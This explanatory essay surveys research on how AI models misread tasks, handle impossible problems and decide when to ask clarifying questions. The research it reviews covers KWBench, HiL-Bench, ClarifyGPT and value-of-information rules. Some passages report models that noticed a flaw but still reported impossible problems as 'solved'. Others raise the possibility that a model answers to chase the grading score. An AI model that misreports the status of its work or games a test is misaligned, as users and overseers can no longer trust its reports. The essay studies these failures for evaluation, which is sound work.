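where *g* and *i* are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that the answer meets. An answer that meets all the mandatory criteria, four of the good-to-have ones and two of the ideal ones scores 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.78.

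Claude Opus 4.6 did best, meeting all the mandatory criteria in 61 of the 219 scenarios it completed (27.9%). GPT-5.4 scored 21.1%, GLM-5 Turbo 20.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 15.7%. These figures favour the models, because Maloo ran each one three times and reported its best run. There were 107 scenarios that no model passed.

The failed answers were often good in other respects. In the scenarios where Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria. Passing answers were similar in quality across the eight leading models, with average scores of 77% to 84%. Maloo concludes that the models differ mainly in which problems they recognise, and that much of their work is competent but addresses the wrong problem.

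#### What a zero means

A model can score zero on a KWBench scenario even if it recognises the problem. An answer has to meet five criteria at once, so a few small lapses can produce a low pass rate. If a model met each criterion 77.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 0.775⁵, or about 28%, of the scenarios. This is only a rough illustration, since the criteria within a scenario are surely related, but it shows that a model with a pass rate of 27.9% could still meet most of the individual criteria.

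Some criteria also require the model to agree with Maloo's decision. In one scenario, a company with six months of money left has to choose between a 40% pay cut for everyone and targeted layoffs. Most employees have signed a petition for shared sacrifice. To pass, an answer must choose layoffs and give the reason that the best employees would leave after a pay cut. A model that recognised this danger but recommended a pay cut with exceptions for key staff would score zero. An experienced manager might give the same advice, and Maloo has no results from human experts to show how often they would pass.

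Maloo also didn't repeat the scenarios with a hint about the real problem. If the models passed with the hint, their difficulty would be recognizing the problem. If they still failed, the difficulty would be carrying out the task or the strictness of the criteria.

Newer models also struggle with professional work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 led a different test, AA-Briefcase, but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Those tasks involve thousands of files, so a model can fail by overlooking a detail even if it understands the purpose of the work.

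#### Design questions in KWBench

KWBench doesn't measure whether models confuse design questions with implementation questions. The manager asked for a set of goals and received one, so the models correctly identified the kind of answer wanted. Some other scenarios do concern design. In one, a company wants its sales staff to pass on better information about new customers. The form has 50 fields, and staff often enter "N/A" or a single full stop. The company has tried making fields compulsory, withholding commission and scoring quality, without success.

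The models tend to suggest another change to the process, such as a simpler form or more training. According to Maloo, filling in the form carefully takes time and earns the sales staff nothing, so the company should change what it rewards. None of the eight leading models passed any scenario in this category. A model could fail the engineer in the same way if it correctly treated the question as one about design and carefully compared three kinds of rate limiter, but didn't consider why customers send so many requests.

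## Telling a misreading from lack of ability or gaming of the test

An off-target answer alone doesn't show what caused it. If a model replies to "How should we build it?" with a rate limiter class, it may have misread the question. But it may also have recognised a request for advice and been unable to give useful advice, or it may have written code because code tends to score well. The test can also be at fault, if the question is ambiguous or the official answer is wrong.

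Each explanation has its own check:

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the task | Have it restate the task before answering | It describes a request for code |
| The model couldn't do the task | Rerun the item with the intended reading spelled out | It compares designs, but badly |
| The model pursued the score | Change the grading | Its answers follow the grading while the request stays the same |
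| The question was faulty | Have experts review the item | They disagree about what it asks, or reject the official answer |

None of these checks is conclusive. Asking for a restatement can change the behaviour under study, because a model that has just written "the engineer wants to compare options" will take that sentence into account as it continues. Asking in a separate run avoids this, but the model may interpret the task differently in that run. A model that restates the task correctly may still give an answer that doesn't match its restatement, as Kimi K3's unrequested edit showed.

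Evaluators have already used versions of the rerun. Ambig-DS paired every unclear task with a clear version, and XYBench let models choose between two finished answers instead of writing one.

The effect of changing the grading is harder to interpret. Telling a model that comparisons of designs earn marks also clarifies what the request was for, so a change in its answers could mean either that it was trying to score higher or that it had misread the request before. NIST, the US standards agency, avoids this problem by defining cheating according to the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model should have recognized that intent. This definition is sensible for deciding whether to trust a score, since a loophole distorts the measurement either way, but it doesn't help determine whether clearer wording would have produced a better answer.

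### A worked case

Suppose a test has 100 design items, all worded as loosely as the engineer's message. A model answers 40 of them well. The evaluator then adds a line to every item, "Compare at least two approaches and recommend one, without writing code", and the model answers 70 well. The missing line can't explain the 30 items that the model still gets wrong, which point to weak design skills or faulty items.

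The 30 items the model gained are an upper estimate of the failures that misreading alone caused, because the new line both clarifies the request and instructs the model to compare two approaches. The grader also looks for that comparison, so a model that understood the request for advice but would otherwise have recommended one design without mentioning any other now passes.

A third version of the items could help separate the two effects. It would give a similar hint, such as "There are at least two reasonable approaches here", without saying what kind of answer the engineer wants. If the model answers 50 of these items well, the hint accounts for about 10 of the extra successes and misreading for at most 20. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the effects add up, and the hint itself may nudge the model towards the design reading.

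The evaluator should also rerun all 100 items, not only the 60 that failed, because some failures will turn into successes by luck. Even then, the gain won't include items that the model misread and also lacked the skill to answer, because it fails both versions of them.

### Wording in human examinations

Examiners face the same problem with people. Exam boards often publish lists of command words, the verbs used in questions to specify what kind of answer to give. "Describe" means to give an account of something, while "design" means to come up with a plan for it. A candidate who accurately describes an existing rate limiter when asked to design one will lose marks, but the low mark is weak evidence of their ability to design one.

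Researchers who study testing call this *construct-irrelevant variance*, differences in scores caused by something other than the skill the test is meant to measure. A long, tangled sentence in a maths paper can lower the score of someone who is good at maths but reads slowly. Simplifying the sentence removes that obstacle. But if the new version also includes part of the reasoning the candidate was meant to do, the maths becomes easier, and the higher score no longer shows how much the old wording mattered.

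The International Software Testing Qualifications Board gives candidates who aren't native English speakers 25% more time on its exams. It also sorts questions by what candidates must do, from recalling a term (K1) and applying a concept (K3) to evaluating and deciding (K5) and developing a new solution (K6). Design questions would belong at the top two levels.

### Fifteen questions that every model missed

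In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) gave 60 models 1,171 multiple-choice questions from 30 of the board's sample exams. They left out K5 and K6 questions, which require essays, so the study contains no design questions. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the August 2025 version of GPT-5, passed all 30 exams. But there were 15 questions that all 60 models got wrong.

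Bad luck can't explain why all 60 models missed the same question. If each had guessed independently among the four options, the chance of that happening would be about 3 in 100 million. The models must have had something in common, such as the same gap in their knowledge or the same reading of the question. They may also have agreed on a defensible answer that the official key marks as wrong.

In one of the 15 questions, the task is to pick an example of "typical input devices" that are "guaranteed to comply with gaming devices" from a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick. The official answer is the touch screen, justified by its use in phones, portable consoles and modern slot machines. Many gamers would choose the joystick, and Ul Haq and Cabot accept that the question could confuse humans as well as machines.

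Most of the 15 questions ask for the best answer rather than the only correct one. Some have very similar options, some need specialist knowledge of areas such as casinos, and some take several steps of reasoning. These features fit different explanations. Near-identical options suggest a faulty question, while not knowing about casinos is a lack of ability. Ul Haq and Cabot don't say how common these features are among the questions that models answered correctly, so they haven't shown that any of them caused the failures. A panel of experienced testers who answered the 15 questions without seeing the key would help settle which ones are faulty.

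They also tested the effect of wording, using only questions that the two top models had already answered correctly. They made six kinds of change, including swapping in synonyms, adding neutral sentences and reordering the options, which gave 515 altered questions per model. GPT-5 answered 93.6% correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 91.5%. Synonyms led to 3 wrong answers from GPT-5 and 8 from Gemini. Scores could only fall from the original 100%, and some of the errors may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, a change that clarifies nothing can alter a few answers in every hundred, which is another reason not to attribute the whole gain in the worked case to misreading.

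### An impossible problem reported as solved

A model can notice what is wrong with a question and still get the same mark as one that noticed nothing. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (October 2026), Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair had a solution, and the other differed in a single value or assumption that made it physically impossible. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions didn't warn them that a problem might be flawed.

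In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 millimetres. In the impossible version, a gauge shows the same end 2.84 millimetres lower than before. Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading contradicted the rest of the problem. It then ignored the reading, calculated the lifted position and reported "solved".

Such replies were typical of the failures of three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5. Together they failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems, and all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11, the model solved a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as solved. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction and might find it useful, but software that read only the status would pass along numbers for a situation that can't exist.

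Sonnet 5 failed for a different reason, lack of ability, although the score is the same. On 14 of the 30 impossible problems, it ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. AI models sorted the replies into these groups, and no human expert checked the sorting. Eight of the 12 replies also came from the gauge problems, where ignoring one odd reading is a natural repair.

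#### What the answer format changed

Yang and Wang then retested four models with a new form to fill in. The status "flawed" replaced "cannot solve", and the form had fields for the type of defect and a reason. It contained no instruction to check for flaws. The table shows the results with the old and new forms, out of 30 pairs for each model except Sonnet 5, which had 16.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Both problems in a pair right |
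|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

From the old form, someone could easily have concluded that Opus 4.8 couldn't spot these flaws. The new form showed that it could, but also made three of the four models worse at the valid problems. As with the clarified design items, the change may have had two effects: it gave models a better way to report a flaw they had noticed, and the word "flawed" may have prompted them to look for one. Most of Opus 4.8's earlier failures didn't mention the flaw at all, so better reporting probably doesn't explain its whole gain.

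The result for Opus 5 also shows that a single run can be misleading. In three earlier runs with the old form, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems. In the retest, with the same instructions, it rejected only 12. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the model behind the service had changed or its results vary that much. They could still compare the old and new forms because they started the runs with both at the same time.

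### Varying one thing at a time

A follow-up, *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026), came closer to applying all the checks to the same problems. Yang and Wang gave models problems about beams loaded by known amounts below or above the collapse load, and about disks spinning at known speeds below or above the bursting point. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most 2 of 20 overloaded beams, although some loads were 30% above the collapse load.

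The models could do the relevant calculation. When asked only for the collapse load or bursting speed, each had a typical error of 0.014% or less.

The question failed to state which of two joined sections determines the beam's strength at the joint, and all but six of the overloaded beams would hold if the stronger one did. Two separate solvers agreed on every answer, but both made the same unstated assumption, so their agreement couldn't reveal the omission. An expert reading the question might have spotted it. When Yang and Wang added the missing rule and said the figures were exact, Opus 5 rejected 5 of the 20 beams instead of none, and Gemini rejected 3 instead of 1. The unclear wording therefore explains few of the failures. In 13 of its 15 remaining failures, Opus 5 still said the load was impossible.

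Changing the scoring had a larger effect on the disks. Models were told that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost nine and "cannot solve" scored zero. Opus 5 went from rejecting 9 of 18 impossible disks to rejecting all 18, and Opus 4.8 went from 5 to 18. Neither rejected any valid disks. This fits the idea that models normally answer because answering tends to be rewarded. But the instruction also reminded them that they could decline, and Haiku 5.5 responded by rejecting 16 of 20 valid beams.

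In their most revealing change to the test, Yang and Wang asked only whether the beam or disk in each new problem could reach the stated load or speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible cases, Gemini rejected all 20 it received, and neither rejected a valid one. But Opus 5 had accepted 21 of those 40 when it had to give a full answer with a single status.

It is unclear why the model did so. Each beam problem asks for four quantities, and three of them have valid values even when the load is impossible. A model might report "solved" to avoid discarding those three values. If so, it should reject fewer problems when there are more valid answers to lose, but Opus 5 rejected 14 of 20 when there were none and 18 of 20 when there were three. The model may instead treat the task as supplying whatever useful numbers it can. That would be a kind of misreading, though very different from answering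 a design question with code, and none of these experiments tested it.

### A low score with several explanations

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which is closer to design work because it means deciding what is worth doing. A model sees two proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher scored higher. Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, with 60% correct on 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and human researchers are estimated to get 77%.

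The models may have scored badly because they judged the wrong thing, although poor judgement is the more obvious explanation. Each proposal responds to a research question, and in 18 pairs both respond to the same one. The models were instructed to focus on the content of the ideas, not on how well they answered that question. When the question was visible, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% on these pairs, and several scored as low as 22%. Random guessing would get about half right, so scores this low suggest that the models were consistently applying a different standard.

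Baig and colleagues varied the wording to test this. When they hid the research question, the scores of five leading models on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points on average, while their scores on the other pairs stayed about the same. But 17 points is only about three pairs, and the five models still scored just 39% to 53%. Hiding the question seems to have removed a consistent error, but the result doesn't show that the models could judge the proposals. Since the instructions were explicit, the error looks more like disregarding part of a clear request than misreading an ambiguous one.

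Other changes had mixed effects. Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' marking guide and 60% with it. The guide explains the task and also describes what good proposals look like, so the gain could come from either. When asked for their own judgement instead of a prediction of a researcher's score, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

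A model can also raise its score without judging research any better. Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier ratings, and the models often used them to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66% with the examples, but that doesn't show that its judgment of research improved.

The official answers can also be questioned. Before discussing the proposals with a partner, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and 17% of the disagreements arose because one of them had misread a proposal. The final set uses only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, but one person supplied 38 of the 92 answers. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' ratings contradicted the official answer. Disputed answers explain little of Fable 5's low score, though, because it scored only 64% on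 the 63 pairs where most of the other ratings supported the official answer.

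## When models ask and when they should

A model that is unsure what kind of answer the engineer wants can ask. To benefit from asking, it has to recognize that "How should we build it?" is ambiguous, decide that a question is worth the interruption, and use the reply. It can fail at any of these steps. It may recognize both readings but write a class without asking, or it may ask, be told that the team is still choosing a design, and write a class anyway.

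### Noticing an ambiguity without asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compares how often ten models recognize ambiguous questions with how often they ask for clarification. Of its 1,000 factual questions, 575 are ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses. In one test, the models only labeled each question as ambiguous or unambiguous. In the other, they were told to answer it, and another model checked whether the response contained a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran both tests with and without Wikipedia passages about the subject.

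The first three columns of figures are for questions without passages.

| Model | Labelled ambiguous questions "ambiguous" | Labelled clear questions "ambiguous" | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked when it also had passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
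| GPT-4o Mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Most of the models labelled well over half of the ambiguous questions correctly, but each asked about fewer than one in twenty. Some models were poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, so Su and Cardie overstate the case when they conclude that models recognize the ambiguity and don't show it. Qwen2.5-14B labelled clear questions "ambiguous" almost as often as ambiguous ones. Even GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which separated the two best, were only about 24 percentage points more likely to apply the label to an ambiguous question than to a clear one. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification every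 time it labelled a question ambiguous, it would have questioned most of the people whose requests were clear.

The asking rates also make the models look worse than they were. The models were instructed to answer, and a response that named all three actresses would count as a plain answer even though it covers every reading of the question. The rates therefore don't measure how often the models silently misread a question.

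Passages made eight of the ten models less likely to ask. Su and Cardie think that models take the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, and don't search them for competing interpretations. GPT-4o fits this explanation. With passages, it labelled fewer questions "ambiguous", whether or not they were, and its success on the ambiguous ones fell from 80.3% to 62.4%. But four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recognised more of the ambiguous questions when they had passages, and the asking rates were already so low that they couldn't fall much. A coding agent that finds a half-written limiter in a project might likewise take it as a sign that the design is settled. Nobody has tested this, and the ten models are several generations old.

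### HiL-Bench

An agent often can't tell what is missing until it has started work. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask about gaps they discover along the way. It uses 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, with three to five gaps added to each. Some gaps are missing facts, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be. Others are ambiguous or contradictory instructions. The agent must close every gap to solve the task, and it can't find the answers in the files or reasonably guess them.

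The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague at any time. If the question targets one of the gaps, the colleague supplies the answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues score the questions on precision, the share that target a gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. They combine the two in a measure called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

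Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that asks 50 questions and closes four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

Each cell in the table gives the result for database tasks, followed by the result for software tasks. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
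|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% / 67.3% | 5.3% / 2.0% | 14.0% / 23.5% | 55.3% / 56.5% | 22.3% / 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% / 67.3% | 17.3% / 1.3% | 22.7% / 27.0% | 54.3% / 52.3% | 32.1% / 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% / 84.7% | 35.3% / 5.3% | 59.2% / 36.2% | 35.6% / 47.5% | 44.5% / 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% / 69.1% | 39.3% / 9.4% | 61.2% / 34.6% | 54.3% / 26.3% | 57.5% / 29.9% |

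The GPT models missed most of the gaps because they seldom asked questions. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task, more than the average of 3.55 gaps, but only about a quarter of its questions were on target, so telling it to ask more would not have fixed the problem.

As in KWBench, a single miss fails a task, so the fall in solved tasks makes the agent's questioning look worse than it is. Suppose an agent asks about each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, and uses every reply perfectly. It would close all four gaps in 14% of runs, and would do so at least once in three runs 36% of the time. The 36% figure roughly matches Claude Opus 4.6's 39.3% on the database tasks.

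Asking every question at the start would not have worked either. Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell from 61% to 11% when it had only the description of a database task and couldn't open the database. The ambiguity in the engineer's message is easier to detect, because the wording alone shows that the engineer may want either advice or code.

HiL-Bench provides less evidence about how well agents use replies. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about similar shares of the gaps, 42% and 48%, and each solved about 20% of tasks. Their Ask-F1 scores were further apart, at 30% and 43%, mostly because of GLM's irrelevant questions, which waste the colleague's time but don't stop GLM from solving the task. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the leaderboard for the test, infers from the Ask-F1 scores and solve rates that GLM made better use of what it learned, but GLM's lower Ask-F1 doesn't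 mean it learned much less.

#### Newer models and other tools

The April results are out of date. On 5 December 2026, the leaderboard showed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32%, apparently for tasks solved within three runs. Some of the rise may come from changes in the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper. Developers could also have trained on the 200 public tasks. Even so, the best models now solve most tasks that require asking, so the claim that leading agents don't know when to ask needs qualifying.

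Training can make models better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by giving it 0.3 points for each question that found a gap, subtracting 0.1 for each one that didn't, and adding a bonus based on the share of gaps it found. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa.

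Instructions matter too, but more for some products than for others. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of task in commercial coding tools and found that agents made little use of the built-in ways to ask. Some tools discourage questions once the agent has moved from planning to coding. Telling Codex, running GPT-5.5, that it must ask or fail raised its questions from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt and the share of tasks it solved from 7% to 53%. With the same instruction, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, asked only about one more question per attempt than without it and solved 12% of tasks.

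### A rule for asking

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the model is to be wrong and on what a mistake would cost. Let

- *p* be the chance that the model's favoured reading is right,
- *L* the cost of answering the wrong reading,
- *c* the cost of a question to the user, and
- *q* the chance that the reply settles the matter.

If the model answers at once, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, the user pays *c* whatever happens. With probability *q* the reply settles the matter and the risk disappears. Otherwise the model falls back on its favoured reading, and the expected cost of a mistake is still (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking is therefore better when

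*c* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*L* < (1 − *p*)*L*

which simplifies to

*q*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Suppose the engineer loses an hour if the model sends code instead of advice, because they have to work out which decisions the class contains and then reconsider them. Reading and answering a question takes five minutes, and nine replies in ten make clear which the engineer wants. So *L* = 60, *c* = 5 and *q* = 0.9. If the model is 70% sure that the engineer wants code, a question saves 0.9 × 0.3 × 60 = 16.2 minutes on average, and the model should ask. If it is 95% sure, a question saves an average of 2.7 minutes, less than the five it takes, and the model should proceed. With these numbers, the model should ask whenever it is less than about 91% sure.

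This is a simple case of the *value of information*, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use in *Value of Information* to decide when agents should ask. Their method compares the best result the agent can expect if it acts now with the best it can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The agent asks if the improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. They argue that this works better than having the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. In the example, the right level depends on how much time a mistake would waste. If it would waste ten hours instead of one, the model should ask unless it is about 99% sure.

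People follow something like this rule. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. They were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if the customer's taste was uncertain and the menu was long. With a short menu, they tended to list everything. In a second experiment, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet". People rated a clarifying question about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale if the kitchen had two cabinets than if it had one, but a third cabinet made no further difference. The rating rose by only about 4 points when a mistake would have worse consequences.

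#### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a model that doesn't ask will answer the likelier reading, which may not be its best option. Suppose unwanted code wastes an hour of the engineer's time, but an unwanted paragraph comparing designs wastes only five minutes, since someone who wanted code can skim it and ask again. In the earlier calculation, the engineer had a 2/3 chance of wanting code. Sending code would then waste 20 minutes on average, while sending the comparison would waste 3.3 minutes, less than a question would. The model should send the comparison without asking, even though the engineer probably wants code. Dong and colleagues' full method allows for this because it compares asking a question with the best available action.

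Users can also correct a wrong answer without being asked anything. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility when calculating whether to ask, and finds that a question often gains nothing if corrections take little effort. Relying on corrections suits a short chat reply better than a change to 20 files. It also fails if the engineer doesn't notice that the model has settled a design choice in the code.

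The burden of a question also varies. A second or third question may annoy the user more than the first, and a question with an obvious answer suggests that the model wasn't paying attention. If the engineer adds "I want to compare the options first", the chance of a design question is 88% by the earlier estimate. A question would then save about 6 minutes, slightly more than the five-minute *c*, so under the rule the model should still ask whether the engineer wants advice. Most engineers would find that question irritating, which *c* doesn't account for. The delay can also matter more than the effort of answering. If the agent works overnight and the engineer won't reply for eight hours, the agent shouldn't stop to ask about a mistake that would waste only an hour.

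With irreversible actions, *L* can be very large. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. If recreating them would take 40 hours, asking first saves more than 20 minutes on average even when the assistant is 99% sure. Some files can't be recreated at all, and few people would accept a small chance of losing them just because not asking saves time on average. An agent should confirm irreversible actions whatever the formula gives.

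The value of *q* may be too high for real users. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. In 43% of cases where an agent proposed a wrong plan, the person's reply left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a simulated user. People were replying to a plan, not a clarifying question, so this is only a rough guide to *q*. If *q* were 0.57, the model in the example should ask when it is less than about 85% sure, not 91%. The agents' questions were also poorly targeted, uncovering 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32% to 41% of similar facts that wouldn't.

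Finally, the model has to estimate *p* itself. If it is 95% sure when it should be 70% sure, it will go ahead under the rule, and the user gets the silent misreading that the rule was meant to prevent.

### Fifty-nine questions about fifty briefs

Yang and Wang (2026), in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, counted the questions their agents asked and the errors those questions removed. The agents turned written engineering briefs into specifications for software that works out where a part needs material. A brief might describe a motor mount, with its dimensions, supports and loads. Of the 50 briefs, 40 were complete, seven lacked a fact that would change the design, and three described something impossible. The users wanted a specification in every case, so the study tests how agents handle missing details, not whether they confuse design with implementation.

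When GPT-6.1 Sol was told to assume whatever was missing, it handled 44 of the 50 briefs correctly and delivered wrong specifications as finished for the other six. When it could ask, it handled all 50 correctly but asked 59 questions. Fourteen of these were about briefs that needed clarification, where asking removed five errors, all guesses at missing facts, or about one error for every three questions. The other 45 questions were about 26 briefs that were already complete, where asking removed only one error, a design in which the model had added supports that nobody requested.

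Yang and Wang also had the model mark each value it had assumed and ask only about those. It then asked six questions, none on complete briefs, but delivered three wrong specifications because it didn't ask about some of the values it had marked. The costs from the request-limit example, 5 minutes per question and 60 per error, give a rough comparison:

| Policy | Questions | Wrong specifications | Time on questions | Time lost to errors | Total |
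|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 6 | 0 min | 360 min | 360 min |
| Ask freely | 59 | 0 | 295 min | 0 min | 295 min |
| Ask only about marked values | 6 | 3 | 30 min | 180 min | 210 min |

Asking about marked values takes the least time overall here, but asking freely takes less once an error wastes more than about 88 minutes. Some of the errors could easily waste that much. One would have produced a part that deflects more than twice as far under load as it should, and another would have produced a part with almost nothing to carry the load.

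A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, asked only seven questions under similar instructions and delivered four wrong specifications. In two of them it guessed a missing load, an error it could have prevented by asking. The other two errors came from carelessly mixing up units, not from misreading the task.

The perfect score is an upper limit because a program with the correct specification answered the questions and supplied the missing facts when none of the options was right. A busy engineer may not know the answer or may pick the wrong option. Yang and Wang wrote the briefs and judged the results themselves, and they didn't check whether the brief answered each of the 45 questions, so some of those questions may have been more reasonable than the total suggests.

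### Should assistants ask more?

The case for more questions is that even a highly capable model can't work out some things. Trinh and colleagues argue that people will always have context in their heads that nobody wrote down. An agent that guesses at this context produces work that looks finished, so the user may not find the mistake until much later, whereas an unnecessary question is visible at once and takes a few minutes to deal with. Agents also seem to ask rarely. In the SWE-chat logs described earlier, they stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. More reasoning may not help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

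The case against asking questions is that people use an assistant to save effort. Dong and colleagues warn that excessive questions frustrate users and make the agent less useful. Yang and Wang make a similar point about their own results, noting that an engineer could be spared the work of setting up a problem only to spend the time confirming what the brief already says. More questions also don't always produce better work. On household planning tasks with simulated users, the agent that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built to weigh the value of each question satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions asked about five times as many questions and satisfied 44%. The selective agent also did about 6 points better than one that always asked.

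Both sides want questions that are worth asking, so much of the dispute is about how often a question is needed and whether models can tell when one is. The tests can't show how often questions are needed in practice, because their designers chose how many tasks would have missing information. Not asking looks disastrous in HiL-Bench because every task has at least three gaps that only a question can close. Four-fifths of the engineering briefs were complete, so questions look wasteful there. Results on whether models can tell when to ask vary with the model and the instructions. In Ambig-DS, for instance, most agents that could ask freely also asked about clear tasks.

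Whether a model should ask about a design question depends on what it would do if it didn't ask. An agent about to edit an engineer's files based on a guess with a two-in-three chance of being right should ask first, because a five-minute delay is minor compared with undoing a design that nobody chose. A chatbot that could reply with a short comparison of designs has much less reason to ask. Developers who want to reduce misreadings therefore shouldn't aim for a particular number of questions, since the right number is different for the two products even if they run the same model and receive the same message.

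## Methods for clarifying intent before answering

To follow the rule for when to ask a clarifying question, a model must estimate how likely each reading of the request is. One way is to collect several answers to the same request and check whether they agree. Developers can also train a model to ask, or have it show the user its reading before it starts work.

### Comparing several answers

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, compared answers to short programming requests. A request to sort a list, for example, may not say whether to sort upwards or downwards, so a model may write some programs that do one and some that do the other. ClarifyGPT looks for such differences in four steps:

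1. It has a model write a few test inputs, then makes many more by altering them slightly.
2. It has the model write several programs for the request and runs them all on the same inputs.
3. If the outputs match, it returns one of the programs. If they differ, it groups the programs by output, shows the model one from each group, and has it write questions about whatever caused the difference.
4. It adds the user's replies to the request and has the model write the final program.

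The check flagged 140 of 427 Python problems as ambiguous. Ten programmers and researchers answered the clarifying questions, and GPT-4's success rate on all 427 problems rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. GPT-Engineer, which asks about every request, reached 73.8%. The participants could see test cases with the correct outputs, so their answers were probably more precise than a typical user's.

ClarifyGPT only has the model write programs, so it couldn't detect that the engineer who asked "How should we build it?" wanted advice. It might detect that some programs count requests by account and others by access key, and ask which is right, a sensible question for an engineer who wanted code.

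#### Measuring disagreement

To detect the design reading, the method has to let models answer in any form. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, do this for everyday requests such as gift ideas. They group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

*E* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. If all the answers agree, *E* is 0.

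Suppose six of ten answers to the engineer's message consist of code and four compare designs. Then the entropy is *E* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. Yang and colleagues treat a request as needing clarification when *E* is at least 0.45, so the model should ask. They chose this threshold for sets of five answers, in which one answer that differs from the rest gives an entropy of 0.50. In a set of ten, one differing answer gives only 0.33, and the model would answer without asking.

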